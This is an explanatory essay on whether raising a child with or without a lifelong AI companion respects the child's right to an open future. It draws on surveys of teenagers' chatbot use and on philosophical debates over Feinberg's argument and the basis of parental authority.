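# Children's right to an open future and lifelong AI companions

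## What are AI companions, and what would it mean to be raised with one?

An AI companion is a conversational AI system designed or used for an ongoing personal relationship. It can run on a phone, on a computer or inside a toy. Nearly all recent ones rely on a large language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text how to carry on a conversation. Many teenagers already talk with such systems about their day and their worries, and companies sell talking toys of this kind for children as young as three. A lifelong companion, one that starts in early childhood and keeps its memory of the person into adulthood, does not exist yet.

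If lifelong AI companions arrive, parents will have to choose between a companion upbringing, in which the child has a lifelong companion, and a companion-free upbringing, in which the child has no AI companion until adulthood. Either would shape the child, who has no say in the choice. The American philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that children have a right to an open future, meaning that adults should not close off choices that the child is entitled to make as an adult. People disagree about whether either upbringing does this, and the answer depends partly on what AI companions are.

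### What counts as a companion

*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) defines a companion as any AI system that provides companionship, whatever its designer intended. The system need only seem caring to the person, and the paper takes no position on whether it actually cares. *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025) reports a survey of teenagers for Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that campaigns on children's media. Robb and Mann needed a description that teenagers could answer questions about, so they used "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want". They gave the companion apps Character.AI and Replika as examples, and also counted general assistants such as ChatGPT when teenagers use them in the same way.

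A search tool differs from a companion because the exchange ends once the child has the information. A tutoring program may keep a record of a pupil's mistakes, but the record is used for teaching. A scripted talking toy plays lines from a fixed stock, so what the child says can affect only which line it plays. An AI toy produces a new reply to what the child has just said. AI toys on sale include small robots and plush animals. The company Curio, for example, sells AI stuffed animals for children aged three and up.

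Because use matters as well as design, one product can be both a tool and a companion. A ten-year-old might open ChatGPT after school for help with fractions and again at bedtime to complain about a friend. If the bedtime talks become a habit, the homework helper has become a companion too, and the parents may not notice. *What Parents Can See* (Berkane, Bischops and colleagues, 2026) used a language model, checked against human coders, to classify 1,628 posts about young people's companion use from parenting and teenage forums on Reddit. Emotional support came up as a benefit in 27 per cent of the teenagers' posts and 5 per cent of the parents'. The researchers attribute this gap to the fact that venting about a quarrel leaves no trace outside the chat and looks like any other conversation inside it. Only 139 of the posts came from parenting forums, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Still,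 a parent who wants to raise a child without an AI companion would have to watch more than the apps that companies market as friends.

### The features that matter for a child

A language model by itself retains nothing from one conversation to the next. To give a companion memory, the company's software stores past exchanges, or notes on them, and feeds the relevant parts back to the model when the user returns. In a presentation on companion apps, Michael Robb said that the long-term memory of one app, Nomi, creates an illusion of a deepening relationship. Most adults remember almost nothing from before the age of three, so a lifelong companion would hold a record of early years that its user could neither recall nor check.

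The stable personality comes from training and from written instructions that describe a character. Vosloo and Aptel (2025) note in *Beyond algorithms*, an essay for UNICEF's research office, that users of Meta's platforms can already set whether a bot is shy or witty, a mentor or an entertainer. Somebody else would have to choose for a two-year-old. Because companies replace their models often, "the same companion" over sixteen years would mean the same record and character description, used with a long series of different models.

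Companion apps also start conversations, unlike a picture book, which a child has to fetch. Vosloo and Aptel list messages, images and voice notes that the apps send unprompted, and they suspect that children find these hard to resist, especially in cultures where refusing an offer is rude.

An AI companion is also available at any hour. Among the teenagers in Robb and Mann's survey who used companions, 17 per cent gave constant availability as a reason and 14 per cent said that companions don't judge them. Human friends get tired and go home, and friendships fade when somebody changes school. Knox and colleagues describe the lack of such endings in AI companions as an "absence of natural endpoints", and they cite Replika users who felt guilty about deleting or neglecting their companions.

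But the company can change the service or end it, which Knox and colleagues treat as a separate hazard called product sunsetting. Though a companion would never move to another town, a business decision could remove it overnight. Children have experienced similar losses on a smaller scale. Tamagotchis, the pocket-sized digital pets of the 1990s, died if their owners neglected them, and some children took it hard. In a gentler design, a grown Tamagotchi found a partner and left. Knox and colleagues present their links between such traits and harm as hypotheses to be tested, so the Tamagotchi is mainly an illustration.

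The company also controls the record. Robb and Mann quote Character.AI's June 2025 terms, under which users gave the company a perpetual and irrevocable licence to what they wrote. A teenager who deletes their account does not end that licence. If their record began at age two, the licence would cover most of their childhood.

### How many children use them

Estimates of how many teenagers use AI companions depend heavily on what the survey asks. Robb and Mann surveyed American teenagers in April and May 2025 and found that 72 per cent had used an AI companion at least once. That figure may be too high. Spark & Stitch Institute's *New Data Reveals How and Why Teens Are Turning to AI Companions* reports the researcher Jacqueline Nesi's caution that some teenagers might have counted any chatbot. The survey's other results are consistent with her concern. Of the teenagers surveyed, 46 per cent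 regarded companions as a tool or program, 12 per cent used them for emotional or mental health support, and 9 per cent used them as a friend or best friend.

*How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey from autumn 2025 that asked teenagers about chatbot use in general and then about each purpose. Sixty-four per cent used chatbots, but only 16 per cent had ever used them for casual conversation and 12 per cent for emotional support or advice. The figure for emotional support is the same as in the other survey, although the two surveys' headline results seem very different.

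A 2026 study by Sameer Hinduja and Justin Patchin, summarised in Florida Atlantic University's *60% of U.S. Teens Have Tried AI Chatbots, 11.4% Use Them Daily*, found that three in five American teenagers had used a conversational chatbot at least once or twice. Of those users, 60.1 per cent gave friendship as a reason and 49.2 per cent gave emotional or mental health support. Those are roughly 36 and 30 per cent of all teenagers, and the second figure is two and a half times Pew's. Both samples were nationally representative, so the gap probably comes mostly from how the researchers asked their questions.

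Some of the surveys published in 2026 also cover younger children, from the age of nine. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), based on interviews in March, covers every kind of AI, including the summaries on search pages. Of the children who used any AI, 37 per cent had ever discussed feelings or personal problems with it, and 13 per cent did so at least weekly, or about 11 per cent of the whole sample. Of all the children, 56 per cent said they would turn first to a trusted adult about such things, 32 per cent to a friend and 5 per cent to a chatbot.

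A later survey, reported in Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), combines chatbots and companions in its headline figure. Use rose with age, from 36 per cent of nine-year-olds to 73 per cent of thirteen-year-olds, although the most popular chatbots set a minimum age of thirteen. Nearly half of nine- to twelve-year-olds had used a chatbot or companion, which is lower than the 58 per cent in the March survey who had used chatbots. Part of the difference may be because some of the later survey's questions covered only free time, and many children use AI on school devices.

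| Survey | Sample | Asked about | Ever used | Regular use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robb and Mann | 1,060 aged 13–17 | AI companions | 72% | 52% a few times a month or more; 13% daily |
| McClain and colleagues | 1,458 aged 13–17 | AI chatbots | 64% | about 3 in 10 daily |
| Florida Atlantic University | 3,466 aged 13–17 | conversational AI chatbots | 60.2% | 11.4% every day or nearly |
| Common Sense Media | 1,204 aged 9–17 | AI chatbots; any AI for regular use | 67% | 52% weekly or more; 24% daily |
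| Youth AI Safety Institute | 1,211 aged 9–17 | AI in free time | 65% | at least weekly: 47% of teens, 26% of ages 9–12 |

The highest figures come from the JED Foundation, a mental health charity that surveyed 5,500 pupils aged 9 to 17. According to NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026), 90 per cent had used a chatbot, and nearly two-thirds used one both for schoolwork and as a companion or when they felt stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed. That category is broad. It would presumably include a fifteen-year-old in Texas who told NPR that he was so afraid of failing a chemistry test that he kept asking ChatGPT whether he would be OK, but it is hard to say whether that makes ChatGPT his companion.

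How often teenagers use chatbots to socialise also varies by country. For *How Teens Are Using AI to Learn, Create, and Connect*, Bickham, Schwamm and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 2,850 teenagers who already used chatbots. Of these, 34 per cent in Brazil and 30 per cent in the United States often used one to socialise, compared with 13 per cent in France.

### Two imagined children

None of these surveys included a child under nine, and none followed anyone over the years. Parts of a lifelong AI companion exist in 2026, such as plush toys that hold a conversation and apps that store what a user told them last month and send the first message. A great many schoolchildren have tried a chatbot, and a smaller number confide in one. But nobody has yet grown up with a lifelong AI companion. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and a child born that week has just turned four.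 Growing up without a companion while most classmates have one would also be new, because nearly every adult alive grew up without one among other children who had none either.

Suppose Nora gets a stuffed rabbit with an AI companion inside it for her second birthday. When she outgrows the rabbit, her parents move the account to a tablet, and later to a phone. The companion keeps its name, its character and the record of their conversations. Nora tells it stories when she is six, and by fourteen she talks to it most evenings, including about her parents. On her eighteenth birthday the account becomes hers, with sixteen years of conversation in it.

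Felix lives in the same street and goes to the same school. He uses search engines and the school's mathematics program, but his parents don't allow him any AI that he would talk to as a friend. Most of his classmates have had companions since primary school. They quote their companions at lunch and consult them after quarrels, and Felix knows about the companions only from what his friends tell him. At eighteen he may get one if he wants it, but he will be a beginner at something his friends have done since childhood.

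Both children have loving parents who thought hard about the decision, and their families are about equally well off. Nora's companion works as its maker promised, and the maker is still in business when she turns eighteen. These generous assumptions exclude toys that fail safety tests, which are easy cases because hardly anyone defends giving a child a dangerous toy.

### Three ideas and two questions

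Autonomy is the capacity to form, examine and revise one's own aims and to act on them. Knox and colleagues use a shorter definition that goes back to Immanuel Kant, the capacity to set and pursue one's own ends. They also distinguish what a person wants now from what that person wants on reflection. Someone who hands a cigarette to a smoker who is trying to quit satisfies the first want but works against the second. Two-year-olds want many things but have very little autonomy, which they acquire through their upbringing if things go well. We can therefore ask how the rabbit affects Nora's ability to run her own life at twenty, but it makes little sense to ask whether she consents to it at two.

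Courts and officials look to the best interests of the child when they must decide something on a child's behalf. The 1989 UN Convention on the Rights of the Child makes these interests a primary consideration in all actions concerning children. They include the child's health, attachments, education and happiness, now and later, but the standard includes no rule for weighing these against each other. Nora's parents may sincerely say that a patient conversation partner is in her best interests, and Felix's parents may just as sincerely say that it is in his to learn friendship from people.

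Paternalism means interfering with someone's choice for that person's own good. John Stuart Mill rejected it for adults in *On Liberty* (1859) but expressly exempted children. A toddler hardly has a choice to override, but Felix, at sixteen, is asking for the companion that all his friends have, and his parents need better reasons to refuse him than they did when he was three. If the state stops Nora's parents from buying the rabbit, it restrains them for Nora's sake, so they cannot simply complain of paternalism towards themselves. They would have to show that the decision about Nora was theirs to make.

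The first question is what parents may choose. Nora's parents gave her a relationship she could not have asked for, and Felix's parents withheld one he came to want. Perhaps both sets of parents were free to do so, or only one was, or each was free until the child reached a certain age. The second question is what the state owes the child in each case. Answering the first question does not settle the second. New York and California already regulate AI companions, largely by imposing duties on the companies, and a state that left parents entirely free to choose could still owe Nora or Felix something their parents had not provided.

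## What does a child's right to an open future require?

In "The Child's Right to an Open Future" (1980), Joel Feinberg set out to explain how adults can wrong a child by settling a question that the child is too young to ask. Writers have since applied the idea to cochlear implants for deaf children, genetic tests for diseases that appear in middle age, and a vaccine against smoking. The philosopher Joseph Millum, in *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future* (2014), observes that most of them assume Feinberg proved that the right exists. It matters in practice whether he did, because two people who disagree about how to raise a child can both say they are keeping the child's future open.

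### From adult rights to rights-in-trust

Feinberg sorts rights by who can hold them. Adults and children share some, such as the right not to be killed. Only adults hold others, such as the right to vote or to choose a religion, because using them takes judgement that small children don't have. He divides the rest, which belong mainly to children, into dependency rights and rights-in-trust. Children have dependency rights to food, shelter and protection because they cannot get these things for themselves. Rights-in-trust resemble the rights of adults, except that the child will use them only later. Adults must save these rights for the child, and Feinberg points out that adults can violate them "in advance". He calls the rights-in-trust, taken together, the right to an open future.

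Feinberg's example is a two-month-old baby. She can't walk, so nobody can stop her from walking down the street today. But somebody who cut off her legs would violate her right to walk there before she could ever use it. The bioethicist Dena Davis, who did much to spread the idea, makes the same point with sterilisation. A girl of four cannot have children, yet a doctor who sterilised her would take away a choice that should be hers at thirty.

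Protecting a right that a child will exercise as an adult can mean overruling the child now. Feinberg writes that respect for a child's future autonomy "often requires preventing his free choice now" (quoted in Jenny Murdoch's *Re-defining an Open Future*, 2014). According to *The child's right to an open future* (Darby, 2013), parents may ration sweets, insist on dental visits and refuse a boy's request for a vasectomy. But their power to refuse him a tattoo doesn't give them the power to impose one, because he can still get a tattoo as an adult if they refuse, while one they impose is permanent.

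In steps, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Autonomous adults have a right to make certain choices about their own lives, including what to believe, what work to do and whether to marry.
2. A child will normally become an autonomous adult and will then have this right.
3. Other people can settle some of these choices while the child is small, either by removing an option for good or by preventing the child from ever becoming able to choose.
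4. Someone who settles such a choice in advance wrongs the person just as much as someone who takes it from her once she has grown up.
5. So a child already has a right that nobody settle these choices in advance without a very strong justification.

Few liberals would dispute the first two premises, and the third is a matter of fact. Nearly all the disagreement concerns the fourth. Feinberg supports it with two values. One is self-determination, the idea that adults should run their own lives even if they do it badly. The other is self-fulfilment. People tend to live better when their lives suit their talents and inclinations, and they are usually best placed to find out what those are.

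### The circle in self-determination

Feinberg saw that both values face a difficulty, because the adult whose choice parents should protect doesn't exist yet, and what she will want depends partly on how they raise her. If parents take their daughter to the mountains every weekend and at twenty she decides to become a mountain guide, she seems to have chosen freely, but her parents helped to make the self that chose. If self-determination required her to have made that self alone, she would have needed an earlier self to make it, and another before that, without end. Self-fulfilment has the same problem. Parents should develop their daughter's interests for her own good, but her good consists in fulfilling her interests, which they partly determine.

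He answers that the circle depends on two exaggerated assumptions, that a child starts with no character at all and that only a person with a finished character can determine anything. A child has some "initial bias from heredity and early environment" before her parents have thought about education, and from then on she contributes to her own making. A three-year-old who hates the cold already affects what her parents do on Saturdays. At ten she can argue with them, and at sixteen she can stay at home. At each stage, the self that contributes comes from outside influences and an earlier, less finished self. People differ in how large a part they played in making themselves, though nobody creates herself from nothing.

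Murdoch finds this picture of development plausible, if partial, and concludes that parents who constantly override a child's inclinations may leave her with less and less of a role in shaping her own life. The political theorist William Galston objected that a right against being shaped would be absurd, because families cannot help shaping children. As Murdoch points out, Feinberg never proposed such a right. He expected parents to pass on their values, and objected only when this left the child unable to choose differently as an adult.

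Feinberg goes further, though, and says that parents should keep a child's growth "natural" or unforced and respect her early tendencies. Critics object that this assumes each child has a fixed nature that parents need only discover. Feinberg can partly answer them, since he attributes these tendencies to early environment as well as heredity. But that brings the circularity back on a smaller scale. If parents sing to a baby all day and she shows an early bent for music, they have helped create the tendency they are supposed to respect.

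It is also unclear why parents should strengthen a tendency just because it appeared early. Millum points out that a lazy child benefits from exercise and a shy one from practice with people, and that we would criticise parents who left their child's moral character to develop by itself. Feinberg can give up the appeal to nature and keep his answer to the circle, which requires only that a child can take a growing part in running her life and that adults can help or hinder this. Early inclinations are still evidence about a child. If a boy has cried before every piano lesson for two years, his parents have learned something about him, even if his dislike of the lessons isn't innate.

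### How open is open enough?

Feinberg's essay is unclear about how many choices adults must keep open for a child. He writes that education should give a child "as many open opportunities as possible", but elsewhere that violating the right closes "certain key options". In *A Friendly Critique of a Child's Right to an Open Future*, Bandman (2001) accuses him of inconsistency for talking of maximising opportunities while treating Amish children's loss of two years of schooling as minor. Bandman would replace the right with a broader right to develop, which includes care and enlightenment as well as freedom.

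Later writers have mostly held either that adults owe a child as many future options as possible (the maximising reading) or that they owe her enough good ones (the threshold reading). Each reading can be understood as a negative duty not to close options or a positive duty to provide them, which gives four versions of the right.

| | Negative: do not close options | Positive: provide options |
|---|---|---|
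| Maximising reading | Parents may do nothing that reduces the choices open to the child at adulthood | Parents and the state must supply as many skills and opportunities as they feasibly can |
| Threshold reading | Parents may close some options if enough good ones remain | Parents and the state must supply whatever the child lacks to reach enough good options |

Millum also describes a weaker interpretation, which protects only the development of the capacity to choose. Almost everyone accepts this protection, so it settles few arguments. People disagree about which skills and options children should have and how far parents may shape children's tastes.

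The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Children’s Rights* favours the threshold reading and divides what a child needs into internal and external conditions. Internally, she must be able to think for herself, find and understand relevant information, and act independently. Externally, she needs a range of feasible and valuable options. The entry acknowledges that there is no precise point at which either becomes adequate, but holds that we can still have a good sense of when they are.

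### Music and language

Suppose a five-year-old girl is musically gifted, and her parents want her to practise the violin for four hours a day. If they wait until she can decide for herself, she will probably never be a soloist, but the practice would take up years in which she might have become a swimmer or a chemist. The Stanford entry draws on Richard Arneson and Ian Shapiro, two critics of the maximising reading, for the point that some fulfilling lives are available only to people whose parents closed off others. If parents must not reduce the girl's options at all, they do wrong either way. The positive version is no easier to follow, because it would seem to require lessons on every instrument.

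On the threshold reading, the parents may go ahead if she also gets an ordinary education and could still build a good life after giving up the violin at fifteen. Whether she could give it up depends on her parents as well as her schooling. Davis (2009), in *The Parental Investment Factor and the Child's Right to an Open Future*, worries that people who go to great expense and trouble to have a child with a particular trait, such as perfect pitch, may come to feel entitled to the child they hoped for and may not tolerate one who prefers something else. Davis was writing about reproductive technology, but parents who remortgaged the house to pay for a violin could easily feel the same.

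No child is born knowing a language. Suppose parents in a mountain valley speak to their son only in a language with five thousand speakers, and he never learns the national language. If they did nothing to keep him from learning it, they closed no option, and he would have no complaint under a purely negative right. Yet he will be unable to study or find work beyond the valley, and Millum notes that some skills are very hard to acquire after childhood. So the right also needs a positive side, which obliges someone to teach him the national language.

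But the maximising reading again has no stopping point, since a third language would open another country to him, and so would a fourth. On the threshold reading, he needs enough of the national language to study, work and talk to a doctor anywhere in the country. Once he has that, his parents do him no wrong by raising him mainly in the small language, and he can stay in the valley as well as leave it. One awkward result of the threshold reading is that a child has no claim against parents who don't pass on their own parents' language and raise the child only in the national one, though some people regret that loss all their lives.

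### Circumcision

Darby applies the right to an open future to the circumcision of infant boys for religious or preventive reasons. A man can choose to be circumcised, but he cannot undo a circumcision performed in infancy. Darby thinks the only significant medical benefits are lower risks of penile cancer and sexually transmitted infections, and since these risks don't arise until adulthood, the decision can wait. He contrasts the operation with a religious education, which many people later reject. The Royal Dutch Medical Association similarly contrasts circumcision with baptism, which leaves no permanent mark on the body. In 2012 a court in Cologne held the practice unlawful, partly because it conflicted with the boy's interest in deciding his own religion later, though the German parliament passed a law permitting it the same year.

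Waiting closes an option too, though the maximising reading appears to support Darby. A boy whose parents wait loses the chance to enter the community as an infant, as his father and grandfather did. Millum imagines a sect that admits only people baptised as babies. Graeme, who doesn't belong to it, turns down a free baptism for his six-month-old daughter, so she can never join. If children had a right to every option, Graeme would have violated hers, which is hard to believe.

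On the threshold reading, Darby's case is weaker than it looks. A circumcised man can leave his religion, marry whom he likes and do any job, so he has plenty of good options. Darby also says that the operation permanently reduces sexual sensation, which would be a more serious loss, but he acknowledges that some men say emphatically that they like the result. Perhaps the better objection is that circumcision violates a right the boy already has, the right to bodily integrity, which would protect a baby's legs even if she were never going to walk. Whether circumcision does violate that right is still disputed, but people can argue about it without counting the choices he will have as an adult.

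### Choosing deafness

In 2002 newspapers reported that two deaf women had chosen a deaf sperm donor because they wanted a deaf child. Davis (1997) had already discussed such parents in *Genetic Dilemmas and the Child's Right to an Open Future*, a paper addressed to genetic counsellors, whose professional ethic is to respect what their clients want. She argues that counsellors should weigh the parents' autonomy against the child's own future autonomy, rather than against the child's welfare. She can therefore accept that deaf people can live happily and still object to parents deliberately having a deaf child, because in her view they confine that child to a narrower range of careers, friendships and ways of life.

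Wallis (2019) replies in *Is it ever morally permissible to select for deafness in one's child?* that a deaf life makes possible some plans that a hearing life does not, and that deaf parents who want a deaf child don't see deafness as a limitation. Wallis adds that extra options may stop improving people's lives after a certain point, and expects a deaf child to have enough worthwhile options if the family is deaf, the child's first language is a sign language, and the wider society accommodates deaf people.

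Wallis considers an objection from the bioethicist Silvia Camporesi that a hearing child of deaf parents can learn both signed and spoken language and take part in both deaf and hearing culture. On the maximising reading, this settles the matter in favour of hearing. Wallis responds that adults who grew up as hearing children in deaf families describe their place in deaf culture as imperfect, and that deaf parents may find it hard to share the hearing side of their child's life. On the threshold reading, the answer depends on where the child lives. A deaf child might have enough options in a town with a deaf school and good interpreters, but too few in a village where nobody else signs.

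Wallis has another reply, which applies only to the choice of an embryo or a donor. If the parents had chosen differently, this child would not have existed, so they have not taken a hearing life away from anyone. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. Davis avoids it with the example of a pregnant woman who deliberately catches an infection that causes deafness. Her daughter Ann, who would otherwise have been able to hear, is born deaf, so the mother has reduced a particular person's options. The right to an open future is easier to defend when it concerns what adults do to a child who will exist anyway, which includes nearly everything parents decide after birth.

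### Counting options, and the value of depth

In *The child's right to an open future?*, the philosopher Claudia Mills (2003) doubts both that parents can keep a child's future open and that they should try. One of her objections is that options cannot be counted. It isn't clear whether "musician" is one option or whether the violin and the oboe count separately. A girl who learns Portuguese might have gained one option or thousands. Without a way to count options, "as many as possible" has no definite meaning. The Stanford entry also cites Mills for the point that some options are worthless or wicked. A child has no right to be trained as a pickpocket, for example.

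Her other objection is that depth in one way of life has value, which a child who samples everything may miss. Suppose parents take their daughter to a different place of worship every week so that she can choose a religion at eighteen. She will know something about many religions but not what it is like to belong to one. A childhood in a single faith or craft can give her a good that sampling many cannot. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry includes a related point from Eamonn Callan, a philosopher of education, that autonomy includes the ability to stick to an aim for good reasons as well as the ability to revise it. A monk who has examined his vows and kept them for forty years is no less autonomous than someone who changes careers every three years.

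In *Feinberg, Mills, and the child's right to an open future*, Mianna Lotz (2006) defends the right without requiring parents to maximize a child's options. She argues that parents must help to provide "a range of feasible and valuable options" and develop the child's skills in seeking information, reflecting critically and deliberating independently. This standard doesn't require counting options, and it excludes worthless ones. It also allows for depth, since a devout family can give a child a whole way of life and still teach her to ask questions about it.

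Lotz argues that atheist parents should not stop their child from going to a church meeting if she wants to go. Millum agrees, but thinks that respect for what the child wants now explains this just as well. The two explanations seem to have different implications for parents whose child has never asked to go. On Lotz's account, they might still have to make sure that she learns something about how believers live. If only her present wishes matter, she has expressed no wish that they would need to respect.

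### Does the right do any work?

Millum's 2014 article criticises the derivation more than the threshold reading, which he finds plausible. Feinberg seemed to suggest that, because people broadly agree about adults' rights, we could take each of those rights and work out what adults must save for the child. Millum argues that this method leads to the maximising reading, because nothing in an adult right ranks the options it protects by importance. The right to political speech, for example, protects an adult who publishes a newspaper or broadcasts on television. If children had a positive right to all the options it protects, somebody would have to give every eighteen-year-old the money to publish a newspaper. The negative version is less demanding, but under it Graeme would still be in the wrong. So would Shamina, another of Millum's characters, who takes a good job in a new city although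 her son's new school is merely adequate and has no music lessons.

He also rejects the fourth premise above, which attributes a right of the future adult to the child. Respecting someone's autonomy, he says, means respecting what that person decides now. If Amitabh lends his pen today, it makes no difference that he refused yesterday and would refuse tomorrow. A baby makes no such decisions, so it has no autonomy to respect.

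The pen example doesn't quite prove this. Amitabh's decision today settles the matter because he is competent to make it, whereas a baby can't yet make a decision that could take priority over her later ones. And people can violate a future right by acting now. If parents sign a contract that will force their infant daughter to marry at eighteen, they violate her future right to choose her marriage, even though nothing happens to her until then. The fourth premise seems true of acts like this, which take a choice from the adult herself, but it fails when parents have merely not opened an option. An adult's right to choose her work means that nobody may stop her from becoming a violinist, not that someone had to teach her the violin. So Feinberg's argument supports a fairly narrow negative right, and duties to provide things must rest on something else.

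Millum considers the argument that having rights may be valuable only if people also have decent options, since a right to own property is of little use to somebody who will never own anything. He thinks this would lead to a sensible threshold view. But we would first need to know which options people are entitled to, which the right to an open future was supposed to establish.

The medical debate about puberty blockers, drugs that pause puberty, shows that the right to an open future settles little by itself. *Pubertal Suppression for Transgender Youth* (2025) appeals to this right in support of a law that gives young people more power to decide, while *Puberty Suppression for Pediatric Gender Dysphoria* appeals to it on the other side. Both can do so because either choice rules something out. A teenager who takes the drugs misses puberty at the usual age, and one who doesn't take them develops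 a body that later treatment can only partly change.

Shaping a child's preferences is different from limiting her options. Feinberg sometimes wrote as though parents or the state should aim for neutral influences. Millum replies that adults have no right that others refrain from influencing what they want, so nobody can violate such a right in advance by influencing a child. A friend may put someone off whisky by explaining the link between alcohol and cancer, but it would be wrong to get the same result by hypnotising him without his consent. Likewise, parents may hope to raise a gardener or a socialist, and may say so, but they may not brainwash a child until she cannot think for herself. Whether their influence is wrong depends on the means and its effect on her capacity to reason, not on whether they caused the preference.

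*No right to an open future* (Millum, 2025) concludes that there is no distinctive right of this kind, negative or positive. It argues that justified claims made in its name rest on the child's interests or on undisputed rights, which talk of an open future only obscures. One of its examples is genetic testing for disorders that begin in adulthood. Someone who opposes testing a ten-year-old for an untreatable disease can say that the result might frighten her and that she can do nothing with it yet. The child also has an interest in deciding as an adult whether she wants to know. These reasons can be weighed against her parents' reasons for wanting the test, and it is hard to see what invoking a right to an open future would add.

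Davis would presumably reply that talk of interests tends to narrow to talk of welfare. A girl whose parents raise her for a marriage they have arranged may be well fed, loved and cheerful, and something is still wrong. Millum can accept this, because the girl has an interest in choosing her husband and an ordinary right not to marry without her consent. The two would therefore agree about most cases and differ over what to call the reason. But Millum is right that we must show that a particular ability or option matters to a child before we can say she has a right to it. The name "right to an open future" is still useful as a reminder that the person with the best grounds for complaint is the adult the child will become, who will not be able to complain for years.

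### The right in a usable form

What survives is a threshold right with a negative and a positive side, which rests on the child's interests:

*A child has a right that nobody, without a very strong justification, cause her to reach adulthood without (a) an adequate capacity to form, examine and revise her own aims and to act on them, or (b) an adequate range of feasible and valuable ways of life, including some that her parents would not have chosen. Her parents and the state must also provide what she needs to reach both, as far as they reasonably can.*

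The negative part binds everyone, including schools and companies. To show that an upbringing violates the right, a critic must name the ability or options the child will lack and explain why what remains is inadequate. Showing that another upbringing would have left her with more is not enough.

The critic must also show that the adult could not make up the loss with reasonable effort. A man who never learned to swim can take lessons at thirty, but he could hardly make up for a childhood without any language. If parents could postpone an irreversible decision with little harm, they need stronger reasons to make it now. This doesn't apply when waiting would itself close an option, as it does for the young violinist and the boy in the valley.

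Above the threshold, parents have wide discretion, although the child keeps her other rights, including the right to bodily integrity. Parents may influence what she comes to want, as long as they don't do so by damaging her ability to think about what she wants. So Nora's right to an open future isn't violated just because she would want different things if she had grown up without her companion, and Felix's isn't violated just because he would have had more choices with one.

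## By what right do parents decide how a child is brought up?

The threshold right leaves parents wide discretion, but it doesn't explain why they should be the ones to have it. In *Parents' Rights, Children's Religion*, the political philosopher Adam Swift points out that nobody would let him raise someone else's child in his religion, and asks why he may raise his own child in it. A child never agreed to live under her parents' authority and can't leave, so anyone who claims such authority needs to justify it.

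One old answer is that children are their parents' property. Swift notes that on the classical Roman view, a father could have his child killed. Hardly anyone defends ownership now. Most philosophers start from the child's interests and disagree about whether anything else counts.

### The child's interests and the parents'

In *The Rights and Duties of Childrearing* (2003), Peter Vallentyne in effect treats parents purely as trustees. Someone acquires the right to raise a child by claiming it, provided that the child would be at least as well off with them as with no guardian or with anyone else who wants the job. The upbringing must also not make the child more of a danger to other people than she would be with no guardian, a test that very few parents would fail. Giving birth does not itself confer the right. Vallentyne would presume in favour of biological parents only because they probably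 look after their children better than others would.

Parents who acquire this right normally keep it, because good parents might not come forward if they could lose a child whenever someone better turned up. It is mainly a right to control other people's contact with the child, and it doesn't let parents block what other people owe the child. For example, a Jehovah's Witness can't stop doctors from giving her son a treatment he is entitled to, and Amish parents can't deny their daughter a high school education if equality entitles her to one.

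Suppose a bus driver and a cleaner have a baby and would bring her up well, but two wealthy doctors who would do it slightly better ask for her. On Vallentyne's account, the doctors have the stronger claim. He admits that privileged people would find it easier to obtain children, but replies that the child's interests must come first. He compares parents to a man whose profound wish for a relationship with a woman gives him no right to control who sees her. The comparison is convincing when parents would harm the baby, but much less so when, like the bus driver and the cleaner, they would lose their daughter for a small improvement in her prospects.

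Harry Brighouse and Swift, in *Family Values*, can explain what the couple would lose. They agree that parents are trustees, but think that adults also have their own interest in being parents. Swift argues that a child needs a few particular adults who love her and have authority over her, because she learns self-control and empathy from people she loves and admires. Parents could hardly give her this if they followed an official manual for every decision about supper and bedtime, so they need room to use their own judgement. The relationship also fulfils adults in a way that friendship and work can't replace. Swift imagines robots that raise children as well as people do, or slightly better. He thinks we could still reasonably refuse to hand the job over, because being a parent matters so much to so many people.

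This interest helps to explain why there should be parents at all, but parents still have only the rights over a child that a good relationship with her requires. Brighouse and Swift (2015), in *Advantage, Authority, Autonomy and Continuity*, ask when "because I am your parent" is a good answer to a child who wants to know why she must do something. It is usually a good answer for a six-year-old who doesn't want to go to bed, but not for a daughter who doesn't want to become a dentist.

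The philosopher Anca Gheaus objects that a right to control somebody's life can rest only on that person's interests. If the robots really were better at raising children, children would miss out on a better upbringing for the sake of their parents' fulfilment. Swift accepts this loss, and it seems tolerable when the child has a good upbringing anyway. It would be much harder to accept if the robots were far better.

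### Passing on a way of life

Matthew Clayton would let parents decide much less than most liberals would. Many liberals think a government shouldn't promote a religion, even one that is good for people, because citizens who reject it would have to live under rules that serve somebody else's ends. In *Anti-Perfectionist Childrearing*, Clayton (2013) argues that the same holds for parents, because children don't choose their families, and families coerce them and affect the whole course of their lives.

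Unlike a citizen dealing with the state, a baby has no convictions to override. Clayton replies that she will have them later, and may then reject what her parents did. Her parents know she might, and they can bring her up well without enrolling her in a religion, so they have a weighty reason not to enrol her. Enrolment includes baptism, and encouraging a child to pray or believe in order to make her a believer. Atheists who bring a child up to reject religion do the same wrong. Clayton thinks enrolment is wrong even if the parents also teach her to think for herself, so he asks more of parents than the threshold right requires. He does want parents to teach a child justice and morality, since other people's independence depends on how she treats them.

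Swift worries that parents who constantly guarded against influencing a child's beliefs would become distant from her. Swift would let a Christian father take his daughter to church so that she knows who he is and what he cares about, but not every week for years, and not to convert her. The father may still hope that she will come to believe. It is doubtful that many fathers could hope for this without trying to bring it about, and Swift concedes that a parent who expects unbelievers to be damned probably could not.

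William Galston thinks that parents may, within limits, have this aim. In *Parents, Government, and Children* (2012) he appeals to expressive liberty, the freedom to live by one's deepest understanding of what gives life meaning. For many people, raising children is an important part of living that way. Parents' freedom is limited because a child is a separate person who may be very unlike them, and because a society needs civil order. Galston would not let parents teach a child to be servile, for example. But he puts the burden of proof on the state, and extends similar protection to congregations and other associations. In *Expressive liberty, moral pluralism, political pluralism*, he recalls that nineteenth-century American Protestants feared for democracy when Catholics immigrated in large numbers, and that Catholics soon became some of the country's most loyal citizens.

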